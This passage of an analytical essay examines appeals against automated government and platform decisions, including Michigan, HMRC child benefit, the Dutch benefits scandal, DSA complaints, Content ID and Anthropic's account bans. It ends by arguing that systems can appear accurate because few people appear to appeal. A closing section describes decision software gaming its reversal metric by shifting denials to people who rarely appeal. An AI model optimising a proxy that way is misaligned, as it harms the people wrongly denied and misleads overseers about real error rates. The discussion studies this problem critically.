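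The agency then reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5 percent of those, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The rate was lower than for the fully automated findings, but it supports Citron's doubts about how much protection a human reviewer provides.

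Cases based on averaged wages made up 72 percent of those reversals. Without them, the reversal rate would have been about 13 percent. The US Department of Labor had rejected averaging, so the agency dropped each of these cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record of wages, which the agency admitted it often had trouble getting. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have broken the rules, but the state could not prove it. For years the state had expected claimants to disprove the same accusation, although they had less power over the employer than the agency did.

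Appeals had been revealing the problem all along, but it took local reporters, state auditors and pressure from a member of Congress to get Michigan's unemployment agency to review cases nobody had appealed. In August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

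### Child benefit and missing return flights

The UK tax authority, HMRC, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family that moves abroad usually stops qualifying, but HMRC may hear nothing from a parent between a child's birth and 16th birthday. In 2024, HMRC tested a new way of finding people who had left by sending the Home Office, which handles immigration, a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office matched them against airline passenger data and told HMRC which of them seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the most complete account of what followed.

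In the pilot, experienced staff first looked for each person in HMRC's payroll tax records. HMRC took no further action against anyone with a continuing job in the UK. It suspended payments to the other 3,656 people and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, a better result than its other child benefit checks achieved, and took this as support for suspending payments before making inquiries. But the other 39 percent had been entitled to the payments it stopped.

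HMRC expanded the program in August 2025, using temporary workers because the experienced staff were not yet available. Managers thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary workers, so they moved it to the end of the process, after HMRC had stopped the payments. The Home Office data also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, a change that HMRC noticed only later. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

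The travel data had several known gaps. It recorded bookings even when the passenger never flew. It did not include ferries or trains, so someone who flew to France and came back through the Channel Tunnel appeared not to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across an open land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes Sharna Vincent, whose family canceled a trip to Portugal in 2023 because of a serious illness and got a letter from HMRC two years later. Eve Craven lost her payments after taking her son to New York for five days, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*.

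HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. It asked claimants for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. Those who had never taken the trip had no return ticket to send. For trips to most European countries, probably the majority of cases, HMRC also sent a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. Nobody had tested the longer form on claimants.

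The latest figures come from a September letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). By July 27, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, and around 14,400 of those claimants (61 percent) were eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90 percent) were eligible.

These are unusually good figures for measuring error, because HMRC had to reach a decision on almost everyone whose payments it had suspended, whether or not they complained. The 61 percent could still be too high or too low. From late October, people could confirm by phone that they lived in the UK without sending documents, so some ineligible claimants may have kept their payments. But HMRC counted people as ineligible if they didn't answer. In January, Marks said that about 5,600 claimants had not responded and that HMRC considered them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000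 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Most of them probably had, but some may have moved to another address in the UK and never seen the letters.

HMRC could have spared many families the trouble. When it brought back a simpler version of the payroll check, it restored 5,327 payments automatically. HMRC therefore already had the evidence for more than a third of the eligible claimants when it stopped their money.

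HMRC maintains that staff, not software, made these decisions, because staff opened every enquiry and suspended every payment by hand. They opened 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week. It is unclear how much attention each one got, but without the payroll check, staff had little evidence except the travel match. The case suggests that involving a person doesn't help much if that person has no evidence to weigh against the computer's.

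HMRC told the auditors that formal complaints about child benefit, a usual warning sign, had not risen. It noticed the problem in mid-October because phone calls from affected families increased and members of Parliament raised cases. Journalists at The Detail and the *Guardian* then showed how widespread it was, and a parliamentary committee demanded answers. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks, far faster than Australia or Michigan had. It probably helped that thousands of families lost money in the same few weeks and that many knew at once the accusation was absurd, whereas a Robodebt recipient with a six-year-old discrepancy could not be so sure.

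HMRC also offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC presented the low figure as a sign that claimants had fared reasonably well, but it could equally mean that few people knew about the offer or thought it worth more paperwork.

The program did find real overpayments. HMRC estimates that the first round saved £60 million, and it had originally forecast a return of £14 for every pound spent, excluding the families' time. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, and HMRC has restored the payroll check at the start of the process. Almost half of the about 650 new cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants, so HMRC can apparently find overpayments at least as well without suspending payments first.

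### When courts agree with the agency

In these three cases, people who reached a reviewer had a good chance of winning, but parents in the Netherlands appealed for years and mostly lost.

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance toward childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the agency demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose childcare cost €11,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent had receipts for only €600 of the remaining €1,000. The missing €400 could lead to a debt of €10,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes or jobs.

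Automation played a smaller part here than in Australia or Michigan. From 2013 the agency used a software model to score applications for risk and select some for manual review. Being a foreign national could raise the score. Staff reviewed the selected applications without knowing why the model had chosen them. But the large debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied whether the model or a fraud team had selected the family.

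The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld that rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law had always allowed smaller, proportionate repayments. Until then, each ruling for the agency made the next appeal less likely to succeed. Under the condition p × V > c, a parent with a great deal at stake could still have little reason to appeal, because p was close to zero. The agency's success in court also made its decisions look sound, but if an agency and the courts misread the law in the same way, the overturn rate will be low even when many decisions are wrong.

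The affair came to light partly because a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept fighting for a group of parents whose payments the agency had stopped on suspicions about their childcare provider. The national ombudsman criticized the agency's treatment of more than 200 of these families in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of Parliament then uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and held the courts partly responsible. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Council of State acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

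### Disability budgets that a tribunal could not change

Australia has since planned another system in which software would calculate what people receive. The National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support such as personal care, therapy and equipment for more than 700,000 people with disabilities. Staff have traditionally decided each person's budget by judging which supports are reasonable and necessary, often using reports from the person's own doctors and therapists. Under the new system, an assessor would interview the person using a standard questionnaire called I-CAN, and a computer would turn the answers into a budget.

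*Guardian Australia* reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to change the computer's figure. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that ruled on Robodebt, would also lose the power to change a person's plan or restore funding, and could only send the person back for another assessment. The government was then aiming to start the changes in mid-2026.

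Specialist reports are expensive, so a system that relies on them favors people who can afford good ones. Two staff members can also set different budgets for people with the same needs. A standard assessment questionnaire could reduce both problems and save people a lot of paperwork.

The limit on the tribunal is harder to defend. A new assessment could help someone whose assessor misunderstood an answer. But if the formula gives too little weight to, say, overnight care, a second interview would probably produce much the same budget. The person would win the appeal but gain very little, so V would be small even when p is high. Robodebt's tribunal could at least cancel the debt of each person who appealed to it.

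Errors in such a formula would also be harder to discover from outside. A parent who has never left the UK knows HMRC is wrong, but someone who receives a budget of $60,000 cannot easily tell whether the formula should have given them $75,000. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, who could check such a formula for everyone at once.

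## Content removals, copyright claims and account bans

Someone who contests the removal of a video often only has to press a button and perhaps write a sentence, because the platform already has the video, whereas people who contested a Robodebt notice had to find payslips from years earlier. In the condition p × V > c, the cost c is then close to zero, so more people should appeal, and on some platforms they do. But the chance of winning, p, and the value at stake, V, can also be very small, and a platform that receives millions of appeals has an incentive to spend as little on each one as it spent on the original decision.

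### The EU's rules for appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how users can challenge a platform's decision:

1. When a platform removes or restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons (Article 17).
2. The user can complain to the platform for free (Article 20). Software may help to review the complaint but may not decide it alone.
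3. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body that an EU country has certified (Article 21). The platform pays for this review, and the user pays nothing or a small fee. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it does not have to accept the result.

Under the DSA, the complaint is an internal appeal and the out-of-court dispute is an external review. The platform does not have to accept the external reviewer's decision, whereas an American insurer does. People who report a post can also use the DSA's procedure if the platform leaves the post up.

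According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through internal complaints, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them. The Commission also found that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law. A wrong decision therefore usually breaks the platform's own rules, and an error is harder to prove when those rules are vague.

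More detailed figures exist for the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms first had to report on a common template. These are services that at least 10 percent of the EU's population uses each month. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up their reports and found that they had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 39.1 percent. The results for some of the services were:

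| Service | Complaints decided | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report how they turned out.

The rates vary too much to show how accurate each service is. SHEIN and Google Shopping mostly deal with product listings. A seller may be able to correct a listing and then complain, and the service might count restoring it as a reversal even if the original removal was right.

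YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that it gets many hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers rarely change a decision. It does judge many complaints to be unfounded. Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who keep filing clearly unfounded ones, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million of these suspensions in six months, more than one for every five complaints it decided. Users who know about this have a reason to save their complaints for decisions that matter, even if complaining takes only one click.

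The large social networks, including Facebook and Instagram, reversed between 30 and 46 percent of the decisions that users contested. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain why they were appealing or provide evidence, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Health insurers say they reverse decisions because doctors later send in missing documents. If the Commission's finding is right, that explanation cannot account for many of the reversals at Meta, which owns both networks, because Meta was reviewing material it already had.

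### TikTok's removals and its error rate

TikTok removed about 112 million videos, comments, ads and other items in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. TikTok's software made 93.8 percent of these removals without human review.

TikTok received 15.4 million complaints, equal to about 14 percent of its removals. Marketplace patients appealed only 0.3 percent of denials, a difference one would expect because appealing to TikTok takes much less work. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of the complaints, or about 7.1 million, which equals 6.4 percent of the removals.

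TikTok reported that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of the automated removals. The remaining 2.4 percent would imply about 2.5 million wrong automated removals. TikTok reversed nearly three times that many decisions after complaints alone, which is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy.

Part of the gap may exist because the figures measure different things. Complaints can concern account bans or reports that TikTok declined to act on, neither of which is a removal. TikTok may also restore some posts that its checkers would still consider violations. But unless these cases make up most of the 7.1 million reversals, the 97.6 percent figure is too high.

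Totals for other platforms need similar care. A platform could in theory count only the violations it found itself or all enforcement of its own terms, and Maynard found that the two counts can differ by orders of magnitude. None of the large platforms appears to have used the narrower count. Still, the share of decisions that began with automated detection ranged from zero to about 99 percent across platforms, so a single appeal rate would combine very different kinds of moderation.

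### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Users rarely take disputes to an out-of-court body. The largest platforms reported 14,989 of these disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5 percent went against the platform. Many of these disputes probably ended without anyone reviewing the post, so this figure does not show that independent reviewers find most contested decisions to be wrong.

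Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Ireland, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It works like this:

1. The user fills in a short online form.
2. The Centre checks that the dispute falls within its scope and asks the platform for the post in question.
3. If the platform sends it, the Centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies.
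4. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision in the user's favor.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026, covers the year to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. It issued 7,378 of those (72 percent) by default because the platform had not sent the content. It disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the other 2,907.

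Counting the default decisions as losses for the platform would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent, close to the 85.5 percent in the platforms' own reports. The figures cover different periods and bodies, but default decisions could explain most of the difference between 59 and 85.5 percent.

The type of dispute matters a great deal:

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturn rate in those |
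|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up after a report | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre can follow a link to read a post that is still online, but it needs the platform's help to see content from a suspended account. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre they could not find the post or sent only the short description from the user's profile.

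The 35 percent for suspended accounts is therefore weak evidence that most suspensions are correct. If platforms are more likely to send the Centre the content when it clearly breaks the rules, the cases the Centre could review favour the platform more than the rest do. In one such case, the Centre agreed with TikTok's ban of a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment.

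A default decision often doesn't help the user, because the platform can ignore it. The Centre still lacks consistent data on what platforms do with its decisions. Some platforms do follow them. A Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The picture had been blurred in line with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March. But after the Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions in hate speech disputes brought by three civil society groups, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

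*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports better data from User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded. But complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta's platforms. Eder, Russo and their colleagues have an interest in platforms cooperating more, since two of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, but the differences between platforms are too large to dismiss.

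For someone deciding whether to file, the relevant p is the chance of getting the account back, not the chance of a favorable decision. Filing is free, but p is below 7 percent at Meta. The Centre's decisions also took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone who earns a living through the account.

Many people also spend time on disputes that turn out to be ineligible. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of those because it considered the dispute outside the scope of Article 21. Working out whether a dispute is eligible is a learning cost, as it is for a patient unsure whether a denial qualifies for external review.

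### Who pays for the review

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that letting users file disputes for free encourages quantity over quality. Their view comes from a working group of online platforms, which have to pay for the disputes, but they have a good point about incentives.

The idea behind Article 21 came partly from an experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, in which people could take a platform's decision to an outside reviewer for a fee that was "not negligible." If the complaint succeeded, the platform had to follow the reviewer's decision, refund the fee and pay the reviewer. Platforms in the game made more accurate decisions when outside review was available.

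The Commission's first draft of the DSA used the same fee structure. The final law made decisions nonbinding and limited users' fees to a nominal amount. Competition then eliminated these fees. Appeals Centre Europe announced a 5-euro charge but never collected it, an Italian body dropped its 10-euro fee, and Hungary's regulator dropped its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026. All eleven certified bodies are now free for users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose.

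Suppose a review costs 100 euros. In the version that Fiala and Husovec tested, a platform pays only if its decision was wrong, so it saves money by correcting mistakes before the review. Under the current rules, it pays the same amount whether the removal was correct or wrong. It can still save money by giving users fewer reasons to complain, but also by not telling them that the out-of-court bodies exist.

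Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms do not inform their users clearly, although they are obliged to. In July 2025, a group of dispute bodies asked TikTok to improve its notices. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year but did not answer a follow-up in December. The delay may be administrative rather than deliberate, but platforms have no financial reason to hurry.

The evidence that free disputes lead people to file too many is weak so far, since 14,989 disputes are few compared with 45 million complaints. Eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe grew ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, but much of that growth came after the Centre began accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, so it does not show that people file frivolous cases because filing is free.

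The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared by outside researchers and published in November 2026, concluded that the system works but depends on platforms and dispute bodies cooperating in good faith. It listed fees as one of five problem areas, along with eligibility, information exchange, notices to users and the implementation of decisions.

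### A text box and three attachments

Regulators can act against platforms with poor complaint systems. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings in October 2025. On November 30, 2026, it accepted Meta's promises to add a text box where users can explain a complaint and to let them attach up to three files. Meta must also reduce the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two.

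Meta's commitments are legally binding, and the company has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. By then, almost three years will have passed since the case began. Meta avoided a possible fine.

The changes should help people whose cases depend on context or proof, such as someone who needs to show they own a Facebook page. But what they write in the text box improves their chance of winning only if somebody reads it. Checking an explanation and three files takes much longer than glancing at a post, so Meta will have to spend more on each complaint or leave more of the reading to software.

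Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that Meta's new features will solve the problem of unjustified account bans, because the company seems to automate both the original decisions and the handling of complaints. Repro Uncensored, an organization that monitors online censorship, has documented more than 700 reports from across Europe this year. Its director, Martha Dimitratou, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. People who contact a monitoring organization have usually failed to get help elsewhere, so their reports do not show how often Meta's complaint system works.

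The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case does not mean Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission currently has no open proceedings about Meta's complaint procedures. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X that covers whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove a post they reported and whether X's complaint system is easy to use.

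### How a Content ID claim works

YouTube's Content ID system makes far more decisions than any health insurer, and much of the work of judging a dispute falls to the copyright owner who made the claim. A claim goes through these steps:

1. A copyright owner with access to Content ID, such as a record label or film studio, gives YouTube a copy of the work.
2. Software compares uploaded videos with these copies and makes a claim when it finds a match. The owner chooses in advance whether a claim blocks the video, tracks its audience or takes the advertising money.
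3. The uploader can dispute the claim. The owner then has 30 days to release it, uphold it or ask YouTube to remove the video, as described in YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. If the owner does not reply, the claim expires.
4. If the owner upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. To keep the claim alive, the owner must then submit a formal takedown notice under US copyright law, according to Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report*.
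5. A valid takedown notice removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. With enough strikes, the uploader can lose the channel.
6. The uploader can send a counter-notice. YouTube restores the video unless the owner goes to court.

Google's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that an ordinary claim affects only the video and brings no strike. An uploader who disputes the claim risks a strike, because the owner can respond even to the first dispute with a removal request.

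YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The claims came from 4,454 copyright owners, an average of about 560,000 each. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. Uploaders who appealed a dispute that the owner had rejected won 75 percent of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit.

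Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, equal to 0.35 percent of all claims. As a minimum error rate, this is less reliable than the 9.3 percent for Medicare Advantage, because YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the owner releases the claim or doesn't answer in time, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. An owner may let a valid claim expire because the video earns too little to be worth a reply. The asymmetry then works in the uploader's favor, since the owner's software made the claim automatically but a person has to spend time answering the dispute.

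The low dispute rate doesn't show that nearly every claim is correct, because a dispute can take more time than it is worth. Owners chose to take the advertising money in over 90 percent of claims, and most videos earn little. Suppose a video would earn $3 and the uploader has a 67 percent chance of winning. The dispute is worth about $2, but ten minutes of work at $25 an hour costs about $4.

For someone with a popular channel, the possible strike matters more than the ten minutes. The condition for disputing a claim becomes

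p × V > c + q × S

where q is the chance that the dispute ends in a strike and S is what the strike would cost. If the uploader sees a 1 percent chance of losing a channel worth $5,000, that adds $50 to the cost of disputing a claim. The real chance may be much lower, especially for someone who is clearly in the right, but uploaders have to guess it.

People object more often when they lose the whole video. Copyright owners without access to Content ID can request a removal through a web form. Uploaders appealed 9.9 percent of these removals in 2025, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. The higher stakes probably explain some of the difference, but the requests are also less trustworthy. YouTube's reviewers suspected a false claim of ownership in more than 6 percent of them.

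Within Content ID, too, the way a claim is made seems to affect how often uploaders dispute it. In 2024, they disputed 1.13 percent of the claims that owners made manually and 0.54 percent of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The manual claims may have been less accurate or involved harder cases that the software could not match.

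### Testing Content ID with thousands of uploads

In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube and recorded which ones Content ID flagged, so that they could measure errors without waiting for disputes. They found a 45 percent rate of over-enforcement (flagging videos it should not have) and the same rate of under-enforcement (missing videos it should have flagged).

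This is the closest equivalent for copyright claims to the inspector general's file review of Medicare Advantage denials. The 45 percent over-enforcement rate most naturally means the share of legitimate videos that the system flagged, so it does not show that 45 percent of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong. The share of wrong claims also depends on how many videos are legitimate.

Suppose people upload 1,000 videos with music in them, and Content ID should flag 900. If it misses 45 percent of those 900 and wrongly flags 45 percent of the other 100, it makes 495 correct claims and 45 wrong ones, so about 8 percent of its claims are wrong. If it should flag only 500 of the 1,000, the same error rates produce 275 correct claims and 225 wrong ones, so 45 percent of its claims are wrong.

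The researchers also chose what to upload, and the system may do better on what ordinary users upload. The audit can't establish the actual number of wrong claims, but an error rate of 8 percent would mean about 200 million in 2025, more than 20 times the number of disputes that uploaders won.

Bechtold and colleagues blame the wrong claims mainly on copyright trolls, people who claim works they have no right to, rather than on the matching technology. The software may correctly recognize a recording but send the money to someone who does not own it, so better matching would not help. The first dispute would not help much either, because it goes to the troll, who can easily reject it. The formal notice required after an appeal is a stronger check, since knowingly false statements in it can lead to legal liability, but very few uploaders get that far.

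Major record labels used the system more effectively than independent ones, so copyright owners also lose money from missed matches. The researchers attribute these imbalances largely to YouTube's rules on who gets access. YouTube restricts access partly to prevent abuse, and it reported that attempted abuse was more than 10 times as common through the public web form as in its other copyright tools. Opening Content ID to everyone could therefore help both small labels and trolls.

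### Banned from an AI service

AI developers also ban very large numbers of accounts. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, bans people who break its usage policy or terms of service, or who use Claude from a country where it isn't offered. Banned users can appeal. Anthropic published figures for the second half of 2025 in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and added the first half of 2026 in July (Anthropic, 2026). The last three columns are calculated from Anthropic's counts.

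| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Some appeals and reversals may concern bans from an earlier period, so the percentages are approximate.

Both overturn rates are far below those for Medicare Advantage or TikTok, possibly because most of the accounts deserved their bans. Spammers and fraudsters can register accounts in bulk and use software to appeal each ban. If they file nearly all the appeals, a careful reviewer will reject nearly all of them.

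Weak review would produce the same numbers. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each appeal, or software that repeats the check that led to the ban, will confirm most bans whether they were right or not. If reviewers never restore an account that deserved its ban, the overturn rate is

g × d

where g is the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned users and d is the share of those users whom the reviewers recognize. The 3.3 percent in late 2025 could mean that 3.3 percent of the people who appealed were innocent and all of them got their accounts back. It could also mean that 33 percent were innocent and reviewers recognized only one in ten. Both explanations can be partly right, and Anthropic has not published enough to separate them.

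Between the two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate more than tripled, while the appeal rate hardly changed. More fraudulent accounts among the appeals would have lowered the overturn rate. Either a larger share of the people appealing had been banned by mistake, or Anthropic became better at recognizing its mistakes or more willing to reverse them. A single faulty detection rule that caught thousands of ordinary users could also have caused much of the increase, as one faulty method did in Michigan.

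The appeal rate is also hard to interpret because one person can hold many accounts. Suppose 90 percent of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to people who registered them in bulk and did not appeal because opening another account was easier. The 398,000 appeals would then come from the other 1.14 million accounts, and the appeal rate among those would be 35 percent. If bulk operators instead filed most of the appeals automatically, ordinary users may rarely have appealed.

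Anthropic could settle part of this by having reviewers who do not know the original decision assess a random sample of bans, including some that nobody appealed. It could also publish the reasons for the bans it reversed. Using Claude from an unsupported country breaks the rules even if the user does nothing harmful, and counting these users together with fraudsters makes the overturn rate harder to interpret.

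Europeans who lose access to an AI service may not have all the rights Facebook users have. Anthropic reports under the DSA only for certain Claude.ai features that fall within the law's scope. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so it can enforce the DSA against ChatGPT directly. But the right to out-of-court settlement applies to online platforms, so a ChatGPT user whose account is banned may still have to rely on OpenAI's own appeal process or go to court.

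## Whether the cost asymmetry is a hidden misalignment

A system is misaligned when it pursues what people measure or reward, and this departs from what they meant it to achieve. The argument that the cost asymmetry creates a misalignment, and keeps it hidden, has five steps:

1. An organization judges its decision system by how much money it saves, how fast it works and how many complaints it causes.
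2. A wrong adverse decision affects those figures only if somebody appeals it.
3. Few people appeal, because appealing costs them so much more than the decision cost its maker.
4. A system that often errs against people can therefore look accurate.
5. The organization keeps the system, or adjusts it further in the same direction, since each adjustment seems to save money without causing errors.

The third step has good support in health insurance, where patients appealed 0.3 percent of marketplace denials and 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. The fourth depends on which number a manager looks at. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7 percent of appealed denials that year, which looks terrible, but those 380,500 reversals were only 0.7 percent of all requests, so the same record can also look excellent. The fifth step has the least evidence.

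Nobody has to intend the result. In that respect the argument differs from the more familiar accusation that insurers deny care for profit.

### What it is worth to avoid a mistake

If a decision-maker keeps the money when it wrongly denies a claim, its average gain from each wrong denial is

V(1 − a·s) − a·r

where V is the value of the claim, a is the appeal rate, s is the chance that an appeal succeeds, and r is the cost of handling one. This is the calculation for PxDx without the few cents it cost to issue a denial.

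If an insurer wrongly denies $200 claims, 11.5 percent of the denials are appealed, every appeal succeeds, and each appeal costs $200 to handle, the insurer gains an average of $154 per denial. It would lose money only if the appeal rate were above V / (s·V + r), where V is the value of the claim, s is the share of appeals that succeed, and r is the cost of handling an appeal. That threshold is 50 percent here, and almost 99 percent for a $16,000 stay in a nursing facility under the same assumptions. An insurer that loses an appeal usually just pays what it already owed, so appeals alone do little to discourage wrong denials of expensive care.

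Other decision-makers gain nothing from a wrong denial. An insurer that only administers an employer's health plan is roughly in this position, because the employer pays the claims. Cigna says that the savings from PxDx go to its clients and customers and that it "does not profit by denying claims."

Even if that is entirely true, Cigna would have little financial reason to look for mistakes. Suppose a neutral decision-maker could buy an extra check that caught every wrong denial. The check would save it the cost of handling the appeals that those denials would have caused, so it would pay at most

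q·a·r

per denial, where q is the error rate. With an error rate of 13 percent, an appeal rate of 11.5 percent and a handling cost of $200, that is $2.99. Out of 100 denials, 13 are wrong and about 1.5 of those lead to an appeal.

A ten-minute, $25 review by a doctor would pay for itself only if each appeal cost at least about $1,670 to handle. For the people denied, the same review would be worth 13 percent of the value of their claims, or $26 per denial for $200 claims and $2,080 for $16,000 claims. The harm to the person is not included in q·a·r, so it matters to this decision-maker only if it makes people more likely to appeal.

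The $2.99 limit is probably somewhat low, because people are more likely to appeal a denial that is wrong. In the inspector general's 2019 sample, insurers had reversed about 21 percent of the wrong denials within three months. Using that as the appeal rate raises the limit to $5.46, which still pays for only about two minutes of a doctor's time. Fines, bad publicity and professional conscience can raise it further, but they also depend on someone discovering the mistakes.

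### Selective labels

Developers who train or test a decision system need labels, which record the right answer in each case. When earlier decisions determine which answers anyone sees, developers have a problem known as selective labels.

Bail is the standard example. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether the defendant comes back for trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come back. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is also widespread outside criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

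A model trained on such records estimates something different from what its developers intended, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. A model trained only on appealed denials would estimate how likely a denial is to be wrong given that somebody thought it worth appealing. If developers included the other denials and counted them as correct, the model would learn that the insurer hardly ever makes mistakes with people who don't appeal.

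The cost asymmetry can lead a system to deny more claims from people who rarely appeal, even if nobody instructs it to. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 hospital scans and 1,000 lab tests of equal value, and 20 percent of each are wrong. Hospitals appeal half of the wrong scan denials, patients appeal 2 percent of the wrong lab denials, and all these appeals succeed. The insurer then looks for settings that save the same amount with fewer reversals, and ends up denying 2,000 lab tests and no scans.

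| | Denials | Wrong denials | Reversals | Apparent error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 scans and 1,000 lab tests | 400 | 104 | 5.2% | 20% |
| After | 2,000 lab tests | 400 | 8 | 0.4% | 20% |

The insurer's engineers could honestly report that they had cut errors by more than 90 percent. The software was misaligned in a narrow, technical sense, because it improved only the metric it was given.

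Statistics can only partly make up for the missing labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the harder case in which the person deciding knew something that is not in the data, such as a judge who saw the defendant in court. For certain ways of weighing errors, the paper can narrow a system's performance to a range. To get a single figure, it has to assume that missing outcomes resemble observed ones among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

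Neither assumption is safe for appeals. Patients know things about their illness that are not in the insurer's file, and there may be kinds of denial that nobody appeals. Reviewing a random sample of denials, as the inspector general did, avoids both problems.

### Errors that somebody will notice

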